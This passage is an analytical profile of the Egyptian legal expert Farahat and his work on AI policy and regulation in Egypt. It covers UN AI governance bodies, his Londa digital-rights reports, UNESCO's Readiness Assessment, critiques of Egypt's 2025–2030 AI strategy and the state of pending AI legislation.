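World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that includes AI, on 22 September 2024. The advisory body's final report had come out three days earlier, too late to change much in a text that governments had been negotiating for months. Any influence the body had on the compact probably came through the interim report and the consultations.

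The Compact called for a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI governance, and the General Assembly created both by consensus on 26 August 2025. The UN's *FAQ* traces the panel to the Compact and to the Advisory Body's recommendations. Neither institution has regulatory powers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI in an annual report, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a discussion forum for governments and others.

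The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants. The members elected the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The UN now requires panel members to disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, whereas in 2023 the official trusted a mix of interests to produce impartiality.

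Farahat is not on the panel. The UN's *Panel Members* lists one Egyptian, Mennatallah El-Assady, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich. His absence is weak evidence about his standing, since none of the Advisory Body's 39 members is on the panel, and most panel members are scientists and engineers. Eight of the panel's 40 members are from African countries, two more than on the Advisory Body, though four of the eight hold posts at universities in Europe or North America. The panel has two members from Arab states, one fewer than the Advisory Body had.

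The Global Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. According to the programme in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, heads of delegation could present their countries' experience before a joint meeting with other participants. The UN's *Featured Attendees (2026)* lists seven former members of the Advisory Body: Gill, Dignum, Dad, Crampton, Thigo, Jaan Tallinn and Yi Zeng. It also lists Egypt's communications minister and El-Assady, but not Farahat. Farahat may have attended without a featured role, but there is no evidence that he did.

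The General Assembly's resolution set up the institutions that study and discuss AI. It did not set up the fund or the capacity development network, which would have given poorer countries computing power and training. Countries outside the seven initiatives now have a forum for discussing AI, but the resolution did nothing to ease the shortage of chips and data that limits what they can build.

### Later expert roles

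Farahat's later biography on Sessionize lists three international roles, including membership of a working group on data governance under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD). His own profile is the only source for this membership. The Global Digital Compact had asked the commission to create the group, whose chair, Guilherme de Aguiar Patriota, was a featured attendee in Geneva. The group's subject suits Farahat better than most AI science would, because data rules determine who may collect personal information and on what terms, and he had raised the same questions about Egypt's data protection law.

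The other two roles are in UNESCO networks. The first, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders, supplies specialists to help governments apply UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Farahat's byline in the International Science Council's study also lists this membership, and lists him as lead expert for UNESCO's Readiness Assessment of Egypt. The Sessionize profile is again the only source for his role in the second, the Global Network of Experts on AI and the Rule of Law. Neither the profile nor the byline gives a starting date for any of the three roles or describes his work in them.

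## Work on AI regulation in Egypt

Farahat has written about AI law in his country reports for Londa and in his 2026 paper for the International Science Council, a global federation of science organisations. According to his byline on that paper, he was lead expert on UNESCO's Readiness Assessment of Egypt. He generally thinks Egypt has produced a good deal of AI policy but has not finished the rules that should go with it.

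### The Londa reports for 2023 and 2024

The credits of Paradigm Initiative's *Digital Rights and Inclusion in Africa Report Londa 2024* (2025) list Farahat as the Egypt author. The volume's Egypt chapter, *Egypt Country Report 2024*, has no byline, but a footnote credits him with the 2023 report. He is also the Egypt author in Paradigm Initiative's *Londa 2025 Digital Rights and Inclusion in Africa Report* (2026).

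Farahat wrote the 2024 report to complement the 2023 one, and found no significant progress between the two years. He worked from statutes, official statistics and other organisations' findings. Most of the report concerns speech, surveillance and data protection. His examples include 6,000 surveillance cameras in Egypt's new administrative capital and a one-year suspended prison sentence for an opposition figure over opinion articles on Facebook.

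The part on AI is about a page long. Egypt's cabinet approved a National Council for Artificial Intelligence in 2019, and the council adopted a national strategy in 2021 and a Charter for Responsible AI in 2023. The charter lists principles such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Neither document is binding law. Farahat reports that the strategy was still in its first phase in 2024, although the government had planned to carry it out by the end of 2022.

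He argues that the Cybercrime Law and the Personal Data Protection Law can only partly regulate AI because they cover human acts, not what an AI system does. This reason is not quite right, since nearly all law deals with the acts of people and organisations, including what they do with machines. For example, Article 26 of the Cybercrime Law punishes anyone who intentionally uses technology to link another person's data to indecent content. It should apply to someone who makes a pornographic deepfake as it does to someone who edits a photograph by hand.

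The gap in existing law concerns unintended harm. If a company's recruitment software learns to reject applicants from poor districts, it is hard to see who has committed a cybercrime. The data protection law, as Farahat describes it, lets applicants see their data and object to results that conflict with their basic rights, but he mentions no duty to test the software or explain a rejection. So he is probably right that Egypt needs more rules, but they should place duties on whoever builds or uses the system.

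Farahat insists on binding AI rules but is open to either a separate law or amendments to existing ones. He thought a separate law might take time and that parliament could add AI clauses to existing laws in the meantime. According to media reports he cites, the parliamentary communications committee planned to add such clauses to the Cybercrime Law, which he welcomes as a first step.

He doesn't ask whether the Cybercrime Law is a good place for them. That law mainly punishes offences after the fact, and it contains the broad definition of national security that he has criticised since 2021. Adding offences to it would do little to restrain a ministry that uses AI badly. In *Wasl newsletter issue 15*, Masaar, an Egyptian group that works on technology and law, prefers sector-by-sector governance to one comprehensive law and warns against rushing. Rules written for hospitals or courts could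 be more precise than a general statute, but they could leave some uses of AI unregulated.

### A score of 32 out of 60

The 2024 volume introduced an index with 12 indicators, which Paradigm Initiative took from a declaration on free expression and access to information by the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. Each country receives a score from 1 (no compliance) to 5 (full compliance) on each indicator. Egypt's scores were as follows.

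| Score | Indicators |
|---|---|
| 5 | National strategies on AI and emerging technologies |
| 4 | Internet shutdowns; universal internet access; digital inclusion |
| 3 | Data protection law; government disclosure of information; children's online safety |
| 2 | State demands to remove online content |
| 1 | False-news offences; sedition law; arbitrary arrests; privacy of communications |

The total is 32 on a scale from 12 to 60, which is just below the midpoint of 36. Ethiopia scored 21 for the same year, but different researchers wrote the two reports, so small differences between countries mean little.

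The index uses different standards to give Egypt 5 for AI and 1 for privacy. Egypt gets the lowest privacy score despite its constitutional safeguards, because other laws permit surveillance and there is evidence of it in practice. A strategy, a charter and "some safeguards" in other laws are enough for full marks on AI, even though the report calls those laws inadequate and says the lack of an AI law undermines ethical use. The AI score would have been lower under the privacy standard. It reflects the existence of AI policies and very little about whether they protect anyone.

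The report also does not oppose all speech offences, despite its low scores. Farahat accepts that a state may criminalise false news, and a note in the index accepts sedition laws too, if the law defines the offence clearly. The overview of the 2024 volume is more critical of criminalising false news, because civil penalties are preferable under international standards.

### UNESCO's Readiness Assessment

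The Readiness Assessment measures a country against UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI. Assessors collect figures and answer descriptive questions about the country's laws, society, economy, research and infrastructure. They also consult people there, then write a report with recommendations.

Egypt's communications ministry and UNESCO launched the AI readiness assessment in February 2025, according to El Sayed (2025) in *Egypt's MCIT, UNESCO launch national AI Readiness Assessment*. Daily News Egypt's *Egypt hosts AI Readiness Assessment Methodology consultation* lists four subjects for the first sessions with stakeholders: policy and legislation, culture and society, research and infrastructure, and the economy. Amr Talaat, then communications minister, presented the finished report in Giza that September. Benamara (2025) reported in *Egypt, UNESCO and EU Unveil Landmark AI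 Readiness Assessment Report* that the European Union paid for it and that UNESCO's office for Egypt and Sudan was the ministry's partner.

The launch publicity describes the report's scope much more clearly than its findings. EU Neighbours South's *EU and Egypt Launch AI Readiness Report* (2025) mentions an analysis of law, policy, institutions and technology that identifies "both gaps and opportunities", but does not name any. Middle East AI News' *Egypt, UNESCO launch 2025 AI readiness report* adds that the assessment would help map progress under the national AI strategy and that the report was not yet public at the launch. UNESCO has since published the report. Farahat's 2026 paper lists it as a reference but never cites it in the text, so the paper's recommendations can't be treated as those of the assessment.

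The ministry therefore helped produce an assessment of a field in which it makes much of the policy. Its involvement gives assessors access to officials and documents, but it is also a reason to check any praise against sources independent of the ministry.

One practical result has been a three-part course in AI literacy, which civil servants took under the UNESCO programme between March and May 2026, according to AI Spectrum India's *UNESCO Trains Egyptian Civil Servants in Responsible AI Governance* (2026).

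### AI in scientific research

In the International Science Council's paper, Farahat examines whether Egypt can use AI responsibly in research. He concludes that the country is ready to use it but has no national guidelines for doing so. He relies on published documents, and all seven of his references come from Egypt's AI council, UNESCO or Oxford Insights, a consultancy that ranks governments on AI.

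Farahat is right that Egypt ranked first in Africa in the Oxford Insights index for 2025, but his other rankings need correcting. He puts Egypt 41st of 188 countries. The ministry's figure is 51st of 195, up from 65th of 188 the year before, according to Cairo Governorate's *Egypt tops Africa in Oxford Insights Government AI Readiness Index 2025* (2026). He also places Egypt third in the Middle East and North Africa, which is its rank among Arab countries. ITWeb Africa's *Egypt tops Africa in AI readiness as strategy turns to action* puts it fourth in the region, behind Saudi Arabia, Israel and the United Arab Emirates.

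Even the correct ranks are weak evidence for his conclusion. The index rates governments on 69 indicators in six areas, including governance, infrastructure and the use of AI in public services. It doesn't measure whether a laboratory has the computers, data or trained staff to use AI well. The 14-place rise is also less impressive than it looks, because Oxford Insights changed its method for 2025 and Egypt's score rose only from 55.6 to 57.5. Egypt scored 100 out of 100 for policy capacity, so its average in the other areas must have been well below that. Londa's index also gives Egypt top marks for policy and much lower ones elsewhere.

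Farahat also writes that there are no guidelines at the national level, but he then describes a guide to AI in higher education and research, whose second edition the Supreme Council of Universities issued in February 2025. The two statements are compatible if he excludes the guide because it covers only universities, but he doesn't say so. He also describes Cairo University's 2024 policy, which requires researchers to disclose their use of AI tools and obtain participants' informed consent. Students generally may not submit AI-generated work unless they have changed it enough to show their own analysis.

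Farahat is most concerned about neurotechnology, devices that record or alter activity in the brain and nervous system. He wants a national guideline on AI in research to include a section on it, because brain data can reveal a person's mental state. He quotes a draft UNESCO recommendation to treat neural data, and other data that can reveal mental states, as sensitive.

Egyptian law may already cover some of the data that UNESCO's wording would. In the 2024 Londa report, Farahat noted that the data protection law treats information about psychological and mental health as sensitive and generally requires explicit written consent to process it. This would almost certainly apply to a hospital's recordings of patients with depression, but it might not apply to data from a headset that measures students' attention, since attention is not obviously a matter of health. UNESCO's wording would cover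 both. Farahat doesn't compare the two texts, although doing so would have given him a specific amendment to propose.

### The government's strategy and its critics

Much of the paper summarises Egypt's second AI strategy, for 2025–2030. According to the OECD's database entry, *Egypt National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the strategy aims for 30,000 AI experts, more than 250 start-ups and a 7.7% share of GDP for information and communications technology by 2030. It also includes plans for a national foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) and a new regulatory system. Farahat also mentions plans for a research fund, with scholarships for young scientists, and for a centre for responsible AI.

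*An Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Strategies in Egypt* (2026), by the Association for Freedom of Thought and Expression (AFTE), is much more critical of the same strategy. AFTE compares Egypt's documents with the European Union's AI Act and with OECD advice to start in a few low-risk sectors. It objects that the government has expanded its plans to courts, transport and energy without showing how well the first strategy worked. It also found that official consultations on AI had involved companies, technical experts and state institutions, but not parliament or civil society.

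Farahat lists virtual legal aid, legal research, transcription and the "classification" of cases among the government's priorities for the courts, but doesn't comment on any of them. AFTE describes one of the planned functions as assessing cases in the light of the law and earlier rulings. The details matter because software that assesses the merits of a claim, rather than sorting files by subject to save clerks time, could influence the verdict, and a defendant would need some way to challenge it.

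The government also wants to use language models to combat misinformation and process public opinion. Farahat lists this without comment too, which is surprising because he has argued since 2021 that Egyptian law has no clear test for false news. Officials would have to choose the examples used to train a model to find false news. If they counted criticism of government policy as false, as prosecutors have done, the model would find more of that criticism, and faster. AFTE fears that such tools will be used for surveillance, and Farahat's evidence makes that fear reasonable.

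AFTE's paper has weaknesses of its own. It criticizes Egypt for having guidelines for generative AI but none for neural networks, although today's generative models are neural networks. It stretches the EU's high-risk category to cover policy-making and the measurement of public opinion. The category includes AI that helps judges interpret the law, but it does not explicitly list those two uses. The paper also calls Egypt's internet among the slowest in the world. Farahat's 2024 figures support this for mobile connections, where Egypt ranked 92nd of 110 countries, but not for fixed broadband, where it ranked 81st of 154.

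AFTE makes a stronger argument than Farahat about data. Farahat presents the open data policy of September 2025 as one of Egypt's advances. According to AFTE, the government will release no data under the policy until a data governance law and its regulations are in place, and most government data is not yet digital. Researchers can't train a model on records that exist only on paper or that officials can't yet legally publish. Farahat and AFTE agree that research is a sensible place to start. AFTE praises the strategy's short-term aim of more academic publications on AI because the gains come quickly and the risks are low.

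### Critic and consultant

Farahat has criticized state surveillance in his writing and has also worked on an assessment that a ministry helped produce. The closest comparison of his own words in these two roles is between the 2024 Londa report and the International Science Council's paper. He signed the paper as the assessment's lead expert, although the ministry did not commission the paper.

The two texts differ greatly in tone. In the Londa report, Farahat describes the "closing of digital civic space" and laws that officials use to justify abuses. In the later paper, he writes of "remarkable advances", relies mostly on official documents and does not mention surveillance. His requests there are also milder. He asks for governance frameworks and a guideline, whereas in the Londa report he asks parliament for legislation.

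The two texts differ partly because a short paper on research has less reason to discuss arrests. The Londa report also gave Egypt full marks for AI strategy and praised its progress on internet connections. In both texts he criticizes the lack of legal safeguards but praises plans and institutions. He remained Londa's Egypt author for the 2025 edition, which came out seven months after the ministry launched the assessment.

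The omission still matters, because someone who read only the later paper would learn that Egypt plans to use AI to process public opinion, but not that the paper's author had given the country the lowest possible score for privacy of communications.

### Where legislation stands

Egypt appears to have had no general AI law in force in late November 2026. Amira Saber, a member of parliament, introduced a 24-article bill in 2024, according to AFTE. In August 2025, the chair of the communications committee said that the government had prepared its own bill. This suggests that officials had moved away from the plan Farahat described, which was to add clauses to the Cybercrime Law. AFTE reported in July 2026 that the government was still drafting its bill.

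The government has since issued more guidance, including national guidelines on generative AI in March 2026. The OECD's *Guide to Egypt's National AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes a wider set of documents for public bodies and companies. The data protection law now has its regulations and a supervisory centre, both of which Farahat described as missing in his 2024 report.

Members of parliament continue to ask for a law on AI. The newspaper Shorouk reported on 23 November 2026 that Osama Madkour wanted faster action on a comprehensive law for AI in government administration. A day later, according to Shorouk, Sahar Nasr called for a legal and institutional framework for the uses of AI. The news site Vetogate reported that week that Bassam El-Sawaf had introduced a narrower bill on digital education and AI. He wants pupils to learn about programming, data science and AI before university.

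A bill on government data may come first. Ahmed Badawi, who chairs the communications committee, said on 3 November that the government would submit it within weeks, according to Vetogate. He described it as a law on classifying data and sharing it between executive bodies. That could help ministries build AI services, but it might not open the same data to researchers outside government.
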